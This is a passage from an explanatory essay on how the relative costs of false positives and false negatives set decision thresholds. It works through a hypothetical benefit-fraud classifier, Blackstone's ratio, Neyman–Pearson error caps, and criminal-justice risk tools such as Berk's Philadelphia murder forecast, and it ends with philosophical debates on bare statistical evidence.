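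Correct decisions can have costs as well as benefits, and these costs affect the threshold. Suppose that missing a fraudulent claim loses £1,000, wrongly stopping a claim does £1,000 worth of harm, and every stopped claim takes £200 of staff time. Counting only the two errors gives a threshold of 50%. With staff time included, a wrong stop costs £1,200 and a correct one saves only £800, so the threshold is 60%. Jellema makes a similar adjustment for an imaginary law that detains people who are likely to commit violence. Detention harms even those who are dangerous, and including that harm raises the threshold from 41% to 52%.

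Tribe also worried that convicting an innocent person may be worse when the evidence against them was thin, and that acquitting a guilty one may be worse when it was strong. If the costs depend on p in this way, he argued, there might be more than one threshold. DeKay showed that there is only one if each cost changes linearly with p. The net benefit of convicting is then a quadratic function of p that is negative at p = 0 and positive at p = 1, so it crosses zero only once between those points. If both costs change at the same rate, the original formula still works, with each cost set at its highest value.

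### The benefit agency's three settings

The hypothetical agency screens 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. A setting's loss is the number of misses plus r times the number of wrong flags. The last column of the table instead counts a wrong flag as 1 and a miss as 10, so the losses of different settings can be compared only within a column.

| | Wrong flag ten times as bad | Both equally bad | Miss ten times as bad |
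|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A (990 wrong flags, 200 misses) | 10,100 | 1,190 | 2,990 |
| Setting B (99 wrong flags, 500 misses) | 1,490 | 599 | 5,099 |
| Setting C (about 10 wrong flags, 700 misses) | about 800 | about 710 | about 7,010 |
| Flagging nobody (1,000 misses) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a miss, Setting B is worse than having no system, although 83% of the people it flags are guilty. It catches 500 fraudulent claimants, but its 99 wrong flags weigh as much as 990 misses. In general, if a system's precision is below p*, acting on its flags does more harm than flagging nobody. This is true of Setting A even when the two errors are equally bad, because its precision is 45% and p* is 50%.

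HMRC could have run the same test on its Child Benefit checks. In the pilot, 61% of suspensions were right, so suspending payments was better than doing nothing if a wrong suspension was at most about one and a half times as bad as a missed ineligible claim. In the 2025 rollout, only 38% proved right and 59% wrong, so suspending payments was better only if a missed claim was at least about one and a half times as bad as a wrong suspension. That would be hard to argue, since HMRC can recover an overpayment later, while a family may need the money this week.

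A setting can pass the test without being the best one available. At a cost ratio of four, p* is 80%. Setting B's precision is above that, and its loss of 896 is lower than the 1,000 from flagging nobody, but Setting C loses only about 740. B flags 200 fraudulent and 89 honest claimants whom C does not. These claimants are on average 69% likely to be guilty, which is below p*, so flagging them does more harm than good. Their odds of guilt are about 2.2 to one, so B is better than C only if the cost ratio is below about 2.2.

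Repeating this calculation for each group gives the range of cost ratios in which each setting is best. Setting A is best if the ratio is below about 0.34, meaning a miss is at least three times as bad as a wrong flag. Setting B is best from there to about 2.2, and Setting C from 2.2 to about 30. Above 30, the agency should flag nobody. This compares only three settings, and a threshold between B and C might be better than both, because some of the 289 people flagged under B but not under C are probably much more than 69% likely to be guilty.

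The threshold for sending a letter can be much lower. If an unnecessary letter is only a fifth as bad as a missed fraud, p* is 17%, and the agency should write to everyone Setting A flags.

### Why the costs do not fix a false positive rate

The formula gives a probability of guilt. To turn that into a false positive rate, the agency also has to know how common fraud is and how well its evidence separates people who committed fraud from people who didn't.

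The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the number of times more common the evidence is among guilty people than among innocent ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of guilt after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With b for the base rate, the odds beforehand are b / (1 − b), and the odds required for action are r. The evidence is therefore strong enough if

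likelihood ratio ≥ r × (1 − b) / b.

With 1% of claimants committing fraud and a cost ratio of ten, the evidence must be 10 × 99, or 990, times as common among fraudulent claimants as among honest ones. Setting C flags 30% of the fraudulent and 0.01% of the honest, a likelihood ratio of 3,000, which is enough. Setting B flags another 20% of the fraudulent and another 0.09% of the honest. The likelihood ratio for these extra people is about 222, which is far too low.

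Suppose that 10% of claimants are committing fraud and the classifier works exactly as before. The required likelihood ratio falls to 10 × 9, or 90, so the ratio of 222 for claimants flagged by Setting B but not Setting C is now high enough. Among 100,000 claimants, the loss is 5,900 for Setting B, about 7,100 for Setting C and 11,000 for Setting A. The agency should move from C to B, which raises its false positive rate tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. If instead only 0.1% of claimants were committing fraud, the required ratio would be 9,990, and even Setting C would do more harm than good.

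The cost ratio and the 91% threshold are the same in all three cases, so a judgement about costs is not enough to set a limit such as "no more than 0.1% false positives". That limit may be right for one group of claimants and much too high or too low for another.

To avoid this, an agency could compare each person's estimated probability with 91% instead of fixing a false positive rate. Flores and colleagues confirm that this is the best policy if the scores are calibrated, but calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a system was calibrated when 1% of claimants were fraudulent. If that share rises to 10%, a claimant who scores 0.5 is about 92% likely to be fraudulent. Unless the agency recalibrates the system, it will not act on that claimant, because the score is below 91% even though the actual probability is above it.

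When fraud becomes more common, the rule exposes each honest claimant to ten times the risk of a wrong flag, even though nothing about them has changed. Minimising total harm requires this because there is more fraud to catch. Anyone who thinks innocent people are entitled to a fixed level of protection will object, and may prefer a cap on that risk.

### A cost ratio is not a target for error counts

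A threshold of 91% does not guarantee that a court acquits ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. DeKay showed that it can produce any ratio of these errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well the evidence distinguishes them from the innocent. Jellema reports that various legal scholars have defended reading "ten to one" as a target for this ratio.

Suppose two courts correctly apply the same 91% threshold for conviction. The first tries 100 people, each of whom is 92% likely to be guilty. It convicts them all, so about eight innocent people go to prison and no guilty person goes free. In the second court, the evidence is slightly weaker, and each of 100 defendants is 90% likely to be guilty. That court acquits them all, freeing about 90 guilty people and convicting nobody who is innocent.

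The benefit agency's figures show the same gap between the cost ratio and the error ratio. With a cost ratio of ten, the agency should choose Setting C, which has an error ratio of about 70. If 10% of claimants are fraudulent, it should choose Setting B, which then misses about 56 fraudulent claimants for each wrong flag.

Raising a threshold increases the ratio of misses to wrong flags, since it adds misses and removes wrong flags. DeKay thinks Harlan claimed no more than this in *Winship*, although some commentators read him as wanting many more false acquittals than false convictions. An agency with good records could find the score threshold that gave ten misses per wrong flag last year, but the ratio would shift if the base rate changed. Courts would find this harder, since they do not know how many of their past verdicts were wrong. Laudan added that other rules of criminal procedure,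 such as those that exclude evidence, also affect the balance of errors.

The target ratio would be a bad goal even if the agency could reliably hit it. Setting B produces 99 wrong flags and 500 misses. The agency could reach exactly ten misses per wrong flag by ignoring 490 of the 500 fraudulent claimants it had correctly flagged. Misses would rise to 990, and the same 99 honest people would still be wrongly flagged. DeKay concludes that the mistake is aiming for a particular error ratio, and that probability thresholds themselves are sound. Cullerne Bown, writing 22 years later, found that nobody had refuted the argument.

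Cullerne Bown does not think this rescues Kaplan's approach, and argues that the law still lacks a rule for comparing the results of two policies. The article gives an example with 1,860 guilty and 8,298 innocent defendants. Policy X convicts 560 of the guilty and 385 of the innocent, while Policy Y convicts 288 of the guilty and 101 of the innocent. A target of ten false acquittals per false conviction is little help in choosing between them, since X has 3.4 and Y has 15.6. But counting a false conviction as ten times as costly as a false acquittal gives a clear answer. Y is better, with a loss of 2,582 against 5,150 for X. Acquitting everyone would be better still, with a loss of 1,860. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to reconsider the ratio of ten.

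### Capping one error and minimising the other

Statisticians often avoid setting a cost ratio. In papers from 1928 and 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed capping the rate of one error and then making the other as rare as possible. When the default assumption is that a person is innocent, the capped error (a "type I error") is a false positive, and the other (a "type II error") is a false negative. The task is then to

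minimise the false negative rate, subject to a false positive rate of at most α.

Researchers usually set α at 0.05, which the economist Charles Manski describes as a longstanding convention in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). This convention for scientific experiments is a poor guide to screening people, because a 5% cap on the false positive rate would let the benefit agency flag 4,950 honest claimants to find at most 1,000 fraudulent ones.

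Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, set out the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test under a cap. Apart from borderline cases, this test flags everyone whose likelihood ratio is above a cut-off, as the cost rule does. The cost rule derives its cut-off from the costs and the base rate, while Neyman–Pearson sets it at the value where the error rate reaches the cap.

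Every cap therefore implies a range of cost ratios, even if nobody has considered them. With a cap of 0.1%, the agency would use Setting B, which is the best of the three for cost ratios between about 0.34 and 2.2. If fraud rose to 10% of claimants and the cap stayed the same, B would be best for ratios between about 3.7 and 25. Keeping the cap would then amount to deciding that a wrong flag had become 11 times as bad relative to a miss.

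Capping one error rate can also leave the other very high. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. To reduce that error, the paper lets the classifier leave some people undecided and measures each error rate only among those it classifies. The benefit agency could flag the people above Setting C's threshold, clear those below Setting A's and leave the rest undecided. Its false negative rate among the fraudulent claimants it classified would be 40%, compared with 70% for Setting C alone. But someone would have to examine the 1,480 undecided claimants, about two-thirds of whom are honest. The agency would mislead people if it reported the 40% rate without also reporting how many claimants it left undecided.

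If an analyst tries to meet a 0.1% cap by adjusting the threshold until exactly 0.1% of honest people in a sample are flagged, the true rate could easily be above the cap, because the figure varies slightly from sample to sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that such ad hoc methods do not reliably control the error. Their algorithm, which *Imbalanced classification* (2020) also describes, ranks the scores in a sample and picks a threshold high enough to keep the true rate under the cap with high probability.

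In the simplest version, an analyst sets the threshold just above the highest score among n people known to be innocent. The chance that the true false positive rate still exceeds a cap of α is (1 − α)^n. To be 95% sure of meeting the cap, the analyst needs about 3,000 such people for a cap of 0.1% and about 30,000 for a cap of 0.01%. Few agencies have investigated that many people thoroughly enough to know they are innocent.

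A cap on an error rate is the better rule when nobody knows the base rate, as is common in screening for hidden behaviour. An agency can estimate a false positive rate from innocent people alone, but to apply the cost rule it must know how many guilty people there are. A cap also suits a regulator that does not trust the operator's judgement. A company that dislikes losing customers, or a police force under pressure to make arrests, could choose a cost ratio that justified what it already wanted to do. An outside auditor can check a capped rate more easily than a cost ratio. Meta's settlement with US states over age checks caps error rates.

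The strongest argument for a cap is that it limits the risk to each honest claimant, however many other people are guilty. The cost rule is better when misses do serious harm and the agency can roughly estimate the base rate, because a cap is set without regard to that harm.

Agencies can combine a cap with error costs, and probably should. Under a 1% cap, the Neyman–Pearson method leads to Setting A, because A catches the most fraud and stays just within the limit. But at a cost ratio of ten, A is the worst option in the table. If the agency treats the cap as an outer limit and uses the costs to choose among the settings within it, it will choose Setting C.

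### When the costs are uncertain

People who disagree about the cost ratio may still agree on the threshold. If one official at the benefit agency thinks a wrong flag is three times as bad as a miss and another thinks it is 20 times as bad, both should choose Setting C. Their disagreement would matter only if the best setting changed somewhere between their two ratios, as it does at 2.2 and 30. Drummond and Holte (2005) note that researchers in cost-sensitive learning, the branch of machine learning that allows for errors with unequal costs, have preferred to compare systems by their expected cost across a range of possible error costs.

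Most machine learning researchers instead use measures that, Flores and colleagues argue, suit different decisions from the ones people usually face. Besides accuracy, a popular measure, especially in health research, is AUC, the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen guilty person a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. AUC suits cases where a budget limits how many people can be chosen and the size of that budget may vary, such as allocating intensive care beds. It is misleading when each person's case can be decided separately, because it amounts to averaging over many cost ratios with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Those scores then partly determine how bad each error is taken to be.

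For separate decisions with uncertain costs, Flores and colleagues recommend measures that test the probabilities themselves, such as the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and what happened (1 if the person had the property, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. It also reflects the average loss over all possible thresholds from 0 to 1, assuming that the decision-maker uses the right threshold for each set of costs. Fewer than 15% of the papers that Flores and colleagues surveyed used such a measure.

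Critics of the Brier score rightly complained that averaging over every threshold gives weight to cost ratios nobody would defend, such as one that treats a wrongful arrest as a hundredth as bad as a missed shoplifter. Flores and colleagues average only over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b. Before computing the score, the analyst raises every prediction below a to a and lowers every prediction above b to b. This loses nothing relevant, because two predictions that are both below every plausible threshold lead to the same decision. The analyst then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment.

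Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but guidelines put the threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. By the cost formula, those thresholds imply that a missed cancer is between about 32 and 59 times as bad as an unnecessary course of treatment. One of the models was trained to work well around 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was worse, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, so anyone relying on that score would have rejected it. But within the range of thresholds that doctors use, its loss was about 18% lower than any other model's.

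The method requires scores that are meant as probabilities, and it assumes that the base rate will be the same in use as in testing. The ranking can also depend on the chosen range. The same cancer model came first when the bounds changed slightly, but it came last when the range included every possible threshold. An agency can test its classifier this way without knowing the exact cost ratio, but it still has to say which ratios it considers reasonable.

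## How can a ratio between the costs of errors be justified?

People have defended very different ratios. The medieval philosopher Moses Maimonides thought it better to acquit a thousand guilty people than to execute one innocent person. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, reportedly thought it better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one guilty person to escape. If these views are read as cost ratios, Maimonides's would require a 99.9% probability of guilt to convict, and Bismarck's only 9%. In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen (2015) quotes both and looks for a principled way to choose between them.

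### Adding up the harms

Consequentialists judge a decision by its effects, so they count all the harm that follows from each error. The harm from a wrongful acquittal includes any further crimes the person commits, and Laudan's case against the criminal standard of proof rests mainly on those crimes. As Walen reconstructs the calculation, imprisoning guilty people prevents enough crime to make a wrongful acquittal about 0.29 times as bad as a wrongful conviction. This ratio gives a conviction threshold of 78%, which falls to about 75% after accounting for deterrence and some smaller considerations.

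Rinat Kitai, a legal scholar who wants a standard close to certainty, objects that people would be better off with no state than with one that can punish them unjustly. Laudan answers that Kitai leaves out the risk of crime without police or courts. Someone who does not know whether they will be wrongly punished or become a victim of crime has reason to want protection from both.

Laudan also claimed that, in practice, the reasonable-doubt standard frees more guilty defendants than even Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio would allow. Dei Vecchi, in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People*, replies that Laudan had no sound basis for the count or for blaming the standard of proof. Dei Vecchi also finds Laudan inconsistent for complaining that the threshold is too high after arguing that "reasonable doubt" is too subjective to set any real threshold.

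Dei Vecchi deliberately does not address the moral argument, so a reader can accept the whole reply and still think that courts should weigh future victims. An agency also has an advantage over a court because it can investigate a random sample of the people its classifier cleared and estimate how many it should have flagged, whereas a court cannot retry the defendants it acquitted.

In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015), the law professor Daniel Epps criticises Blackstone's maxim on different grounds. He argues that a system that favours acquittal changes how police, prosecutors, legislators and voters behave, and that their reactions could do more harm than favouring acquittal prevents. For example, legislators who expected many guilty defendants to escape conviction might lengthen sentences, and the innocent people courts still convicted would serve the longer terms.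 Epps admits that the size of such effects is uncertain.

In *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, Johnson doubts that the effects exist and defends the maxim as a way to promote equality. According to Epps's rejoinder, *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Johnson argues that many of the same pressures would operate whatever the balance of errors. Without measurements of the effects, the exchange gives an official little reason to raise or lower a threshold.

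### How people respond to the threshold

In *Burden of Proof* (2011), the law professor Louis Kaplow argues that the required strength of evidence should depend on how the requirement changes people's behaviour before anyone makes an error. Requiring weaker evidence may deter more people from harmful acts, but it may also have a chilling effect, where people give up harmless or useful acts because they fear a mistaken penalty. These effects depend on almost entirely different facts from the ones behind the traditional standards of proof.

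In the simplest models, people only choose whether to do something harmful. The best threshold is then the one that most increases a person's chance of being penalized if they do it rather than not, as Kaplow explains in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. For a classifier, that increase is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the invented benefit agency, it is 79 percentage points for Setting A, about 50 for Setting B and about 30 for Setting C. Setting A therefore deters fraud best, although it is the worst of the three if a wrong flag is ten times as bad as a miss.

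The answer can change once honest people react too, as they do in the models of Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2011). Suppose the 1% risk of a wrong flag under Setting A deters 2,000 eligible people from claiming. The system then harms 2,990 honest people, but a count of false positives includes only 990 of them. Kaplow also treats the threshold as one of several instruments. An agency could keep a strict threshold and deter fraud by checking more claims or raising the penalty.

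*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* applies similar reasoning to whole legal systems. It suggests that the standard of proof in common-law countries may give people the best incentives, and that the higher standard in civil-law countries makes sense if avoiding errors also matters for its own sake.

This approach works best where people know the rules and can adjust to them. Robert Dillon could not have made himself look less like the man in the footage, so neither deterrence nor chilling explains what was wrong with his arrest. Walen objects more fundamentally that a civil trial exists to do justice between two people, and that governments should influence behaviour by other means, such as taxes, fines and policing. The objection is weaker against benefit checks, which are already a kind of policing.

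### Doing harm and allowing it

Walen objects to consequentialism mainly because it can justify punishing people who are probably innocent. Suppose each execution of a murderer deterred ten murders. Acquitting a murderer would then lead to ten deaths and executing an innocent person would lead to one, so the threshold for execution would be a 1/11 probability of guilt, or about 9%.

Many people would reject that result because they think it matters who does the harm. When a court convicts an innocent person, the state itself wrongs them, whereas when it acquits a guilty person who later attacks someone, the state has only failed to prevent a wrong. The philosopher Adam Hosein defends a version of this view, on which agents bear special responsibility for what they themselves do to people, as opposed to what others do.

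Walen thinks this argument conflates two ideas, one of which concerns the agent. A private individual may refuse to make large sacrifices for strangers because they have their own life to lead. A state lacks that excuse, because it has no life of its own and exists to serve its citizens.

The other idea concerns whether one person's claim not to be harmed is stronger than another's claim to be saved. Walen thinks it is, but only slightly. Most people accept that someone may divert a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to a side track where it would kill one. They object much more to pushing a bystander in front of the trolley to stop it, which uses that person as a tool. A government that framed an innocent person to frighten others would use that person in the same way. On Walen's view, a defendant whom a jury convicts by honest mistake is more like the person on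 the side track.

The comparison with the side track fits less well when punishment is meant to deter, because the court then makes an example of the innocent defendant, though unknowingly. Still, anyone who relies on the difference between doing and allowing has to explain why it justifies a factor of ten.

### What punishment presupposes

Walen nevertheless defends a threshold of roughly 90%. The defence is retributive, meaning it starts from the idea that the state may punish only people who deserve it. In Walen's view, deterrence and public safety are good reasons to punish only once a court has established guilt, so they should not influence the choice of a standard of proof. If the state accepted weaker evidence because convictions prevent crime, it would be treating people as guilty because punishing them was useful.

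That leaves only the value of giving guilty people what they deserve to weigh against the harm of punishing an innocent person. To show that giving people what they deserve has some value, Walen describes a rapist who has been left harmless by an accident and agrees to appear in fake prison films so that the public believes he is being punished. Most people think he should go to prison anyway.

But Walen argues that this value must be fairly small. People often admire mercy, and governments spend money on roads and schools that they could have spent on prosecuting more crimes. Ten years in prison is a concrete loss to an innocent person, whereas no particular person loses much when a harmless offender goes unpunished. Walen concludes that the threshold should be well above 50% and below 99%, and suggests 90% as a personal judgement. The threshold should stay roughly constant across crimes,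 because graver crimes usually carry heavier penalties, which make both errors worse.

This argument establishes which considerations count, but not how much weight to give each one. It also excludes future victims, although Walen thinks their claims are almost as strong as a defendant's. Walen would protect them through policing or, if adequate policing could not keep them safe, through preventive detention, which needs a separate justification.

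### Companies and refusals

Outside the criminal courts, the argument applies only if a decision presupposes guilt. Walen suggests that the same model could cover other bodies entitled to punish, such as churches and families. By that reasoning, an online marketplace that bans a seller as a penalty for fraud should not accept weaker evidence merely because bans deter other sellers. For minor penalties that carry little stigma, such as small fines, Walen would take consequences into account and might accept a standard of proof of 75%, or even the civil standard.

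Refusing someone usually doesn't presuppose that they are guilty of anything. A lender that turns down an applicant is predicting what the applicant will do, so it may consider the consequences of each kind of error. But it should then include the consequences for the applicant, which a company has little commercial reason to do. A company also can't easily use the excuse that individuals have for not helping strangers, because Walen bases that excuse on an individual having a life to lead.

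One way to test a company's policy is to work out what cost ratio would justify it. Bushway, in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*, estimates this ratio for the use of incarceration records in hiring. To take an invented example, suppose 5% of applicants with a record would seriously harm the employer. An employer who rejects them all is acting as though one bad hire were at least 19 times as bad as turning away one good worker. The employer can then decide whether to defend that ratio.

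### Asking people for a ratio

A government could also ask the public how bad each error is. Americans rate wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally bad, according to Criminal Legal News' *Aversion to Error*. If that view were taken literally, juries could convict when the probability of guilt was just over 50%, far below what any court means by reasonable doubt.

Jellema reviews surveys about preventing violence and finds no consensus on the ratio. In 2011 Scurich and John asked former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists about physical restraints in hospitals. The median patient thought that one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. By the cost formula, the patients would require 99% certainty that a restraint was needed, and the psychiatrists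 12.5%. When Monahan and Silver asked judges how likely violence must be to justify a short commitment to hospital, their answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

An average of the patients' and doctors' answers would mostly reflect how many of each took part, so the survey is more useful as a reason not to ask only one group.

Jellema instead recommends reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of revising general principles and particular judgements until they agree. An official lists the costs and benefits of each outcome, gives them relative values, calculates the resulting threshold and considers whether that threshold is reasonable. If it isn't, the official rechecks the earlier steps for mistakes. In a 1981 survey about convictions, some respondents changed their values after researchers showed them how low a standard of proof those values implied.

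Jellema's own example is the imaginary law that detains people for up to two years if they are likely to commit violence. Jellema first follows a 1977 suggestion by Monahan and treats a miss as ten times as bad as a needless detention, which gives a threshold of about 10%. Jellema finds this far too low and goes back to Monahan's text, which compared a killing with three days in hospital. Two years is much longer, and most violence is less serious than murder. Jellema therefore treats a needless detention as 0.7 times as bad as a miss, which raises the threshold to about 50%.

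The change is persuasive because Monahan's comparison did not fit the law, whatever threshold it produced. An official who changed the value only to reach a comfortable answer would not have justified the new value. Reflective equilibrium cannot guarantee agreement, because patients and doctors might find different thresholds reasonable. But each side would have to state assumptions that the other could challenge.

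Jellema also shows how much the threshold depends on the individual case. It might be 9% if a few days' detention would prevent a murder, but it might be 91% if the choice is between two years' detention and an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt.

### The ratios officials chose

Officials have chosen ratios for several forecasting tools that Richard Berk, of the University of Pennsylvania, has developed with colleagues. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the best documented of these tools. Philadelphia's probation and parole department wanted to know which people under its supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. When the researchers pressed for a figure, administrators agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a wrong flag, which reverses Blackstone's ratio.

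The administrators reasoned that a flag would lead to closer supervision and more services, which might help people even if they were never going to kill anyone. They also expected many of the wrongly flagged people to commit other serious crimes. Blackstone was writing about criminal punishment, so his ratio and theirs could both be right.

The administrators had their own stake in the ratio, however. Berk and colleagues note that murders strongly affect how the public judges the department. Few people hear about a harmless person who is supervised needlessly. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, misses such as Michael Eric Ballard, a parolee who killed four people, can put pressure on decision-makers. People under supervision might have proposed a very different ratio, as the psychiatric patients did.

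The tool also failed by the administrators' own ratio. The researchers tested it on about 33,000 people whose records they had not used to build it. It correctly flagged 147 people, wrongly flagged 2,193 and missed 198. That is about 15 wrong flags for every right one, when the chosen ratio justifies at most ten. A criticism, *The use of cost information when defining critical values* (2009), calculates a total loss of 4,173, counting each wrong flag as 1. Flagging nobody would have produced a smaller loss, 3,480.

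The researchers adjusted the model until it produced about ten wrong flags for each miss. They used a cost ratio as a target for error counts, the mistake DeKay described in 1996. The tool would have been worth using if a miss was more than about 15 times as bad as a wrong flag. The administrators might have accepted that, since they thought a wrong flag was mild, and the critic suggests that a ratio of ten may have been too low.

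Later tools for predicting violence also treat a miss as the worse error. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) uses a ratio of five to one. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses eight to one for predicting violence after release, where a wrong flag could keep someone in custody. For one group of offenders, 85% of that tool's forecasts of violence were wrong. The eight-to-one ratio still justifies acting on those forecasts, because it requires only an 11% chance of violence and 15% of them were right. Anyone who objects to acting on them therefore has to challenge the ratio.

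The same researchers' tools do not always reverse Blackstone's ratio. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), officials in charge of arraignments, the court hearings soon after an arrest, provisionally weighted all errors equally. In their work on missed court dates, Berk and colleagues treated wrongly predicting a no-show as twice as bad as failing to predict one, which local officials preferred because jail space was short. Defendants benefited from that ratio, but a new jail would have removed the reason for it.

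### Should anyone state the number?

Laurence Tribe objected to putting a number on reasonable doubt because he thought it too harmful for a society to state how much risk of convicting innocent people it accepts. He also worried that numbers would lead jurors to see their task as mechanical. Walen is partly sympathetic, and suggests that jurors who understand what is at stake could strike the balance without a number.

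However, decisions imply a ratio even when nobody states one. As Kaplow points out, a court that treats cases consistently must have some probability below which it acquits and above which it convicts. *The presumption of innocence's Janus head in data driven government* (Sommerer, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, software that labels defendants high-risk if they resemble a group in which 8% of people were later arrested for a violent crime. A judge deciding on bail usually sees the label without the percentage. A judge who detains everyone with the label implicitly treats a miss as at least 11.5 times as bad as a needless detention. Sommerer considers a mistaken high-risk label the same kind of error as a mistaken conviction, and calls for a public debate about how many such errors to tolerate.

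Tribe's objection is weaker for software, which needs a number whether or not the public sees it. Publishing the ratio also lets outsiders check whether a tool meets it. The critic of the Philadelphia tool could show that it failed the department's own standard because Berk and colleagues had published both the ratio and the error counts.

### Detention after a domestic violence arrest

After an arrest for domestic violence, an American magistrate decides whether to release the person until the next hearing, often quickly and with little information. *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence* (Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, 2016) presents a forecast developed from over 28,000 such cases in one metropolitan area. Police there re-arrested about 20% of released people for domestic violence within two years. If magistrates released only people forecast not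 to be re-arrested, that figure could fall to about 10%.

The case for detention is strong from the victim's side because domestic violence often recurs, and arrest figures leave out the many incidents without an arrest. Many of the people consulted thought it far worse to release someone who then commits a brutal assault than to detain someone needlessly. The developers therefore designed the tool to produce more wrong flags than misses, as PhillyVoice reported.

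Suppose a wrong release is ten times as bad as a needless detention. The magistrate should then detain anyone with at least a 9% chance of re-arrest. Even the people the model clears have a higher chance than that on average, so the magistrate would have to jail most of them too, and the forecast would make little difference.

The person under arrest also has a strong claim to avoid needless detention, since no court has convicted them. Even a few needless days in jail can make someone lose their job, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2016). The whole household may lose that income, including the victim if the two live together. If a needless detention is ten times as bad as a wrong release, the magistrate must be at least 91% sure that detention is needed before ordering it, and would release nearly everyone.

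Few people would defend that ratio if the likely result of a miss were a serious injury. It is less extreme if the likely result were an incident without physical injury, which the model forecasts separately. A magistrate could reasonably use a different ratio for each outcome.

Detention before trial is not supposed to be a punishment, so Walen's 90% does not settle the question. Walen argues that the victim's claim to protection is nearly as strong as the arrested person's claim to liberty, but that the state may detain someone as a precaution only if adequate policing could not keep others safe. That is a reason to look for something milder than jail. Officials in the area were considering programmes that try to change offenders' behaviour while keeping victims safe.

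Suppose that sending someone to a programme needlessly is a fifth as bad as the violence the programme would prevent in a dangerous person, after allowing for how often the programme fails. The magistrate should then refer people whose chance of re-arrest is above 17%. That includes the average arrested person, whose chance is 20%, but the magistrate should release the average person cleared by the model without requiring them to attend the programme.

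## Is a high probability enough to act against an individual?

The magistrate's forecast for one person is based on how often police re-arrested other people. The cost formula uses that frequency as the person's own probability and checks only whether it is above a threshold. Many philosophers and some judges object to acting against someone on such bare statistical evidence, which shows how common a property is in a group but nothing that distinguishes the person within it.

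### The proof paradox

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen published the best-known civil example in 1977. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) retells a version in which 1,000 people watched a rodeo but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can testify who climbed the fence. If they sue one spectator for the price of admission, there is a 50.1% probability that this person is a gatecrasher. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, so the organisers should win. They could then sue the other 999 on the same evidence and win every time, collecting from 499 people who had already paid.

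In the criminal example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a prison yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One refuses to join in, and no evidence shows which one. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, which is above the rough 95% threshold for a criminal conviction, yet few people would convict any of them.

In the blue bus case, a bus injures a pedestrian, who cannot say which company it belonged to. The Blue Bus Company runs 75% of the buses on that route, and there is no other evidence. Many people think the company should not have to pay. But suppose a witness identifies the bus as the company's, and such a witness is right about 70% of the time. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) points out that a court would readily accept that testimony and could decide the case on it.

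In *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, Holm (2023) makes the same comparison using the prison yard case and a witness who is right 95% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a court that knew that 99 of the 100 took part and also heard the witness would have a probability of about 99.95%. The puzzle remains if the court has only the witness's testimony.

Psychologists call the reluctance to rely on bare statistics the Wells effect, after Gary Wells, who described it. This reluctance may simply be a bias, as Ross notes, so anyone who wants courts or agencies to respect it has to justify it.

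### What might a statistic lack?

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that a high probability is not enough because the evidence must also be causally connected to the event. In Thomson's example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road on a night when Red Cab operates six of every ten cabs in town. A witness's report that the cab looked red is individualised evidence, because the cab's colour would have caused the report. Evidence that Red Cab gave its drivers a drunken party that evening would also count, since the party could have caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs is not individualised evidence, because it neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

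Statistics can also be causally linked to an individual case. If the racial make-up of a firm's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Thomson therefore treats the figures as individualised evidence in that applicant's case. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson thought the causal link matters because a verdict should not be correct by luck.

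The causal link exists only if the accusation is true. If a green cab hit Mrs Smith and the witness misread its colour, no red cab caused the testimony. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, object that a jury would have to know who was responsible before it could tell whether the evidence qualified. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, adds that some bare statistics do have a causal link, since the figure would have been 98 out of 100 if a guilty prisoner had stayed out of the attack.

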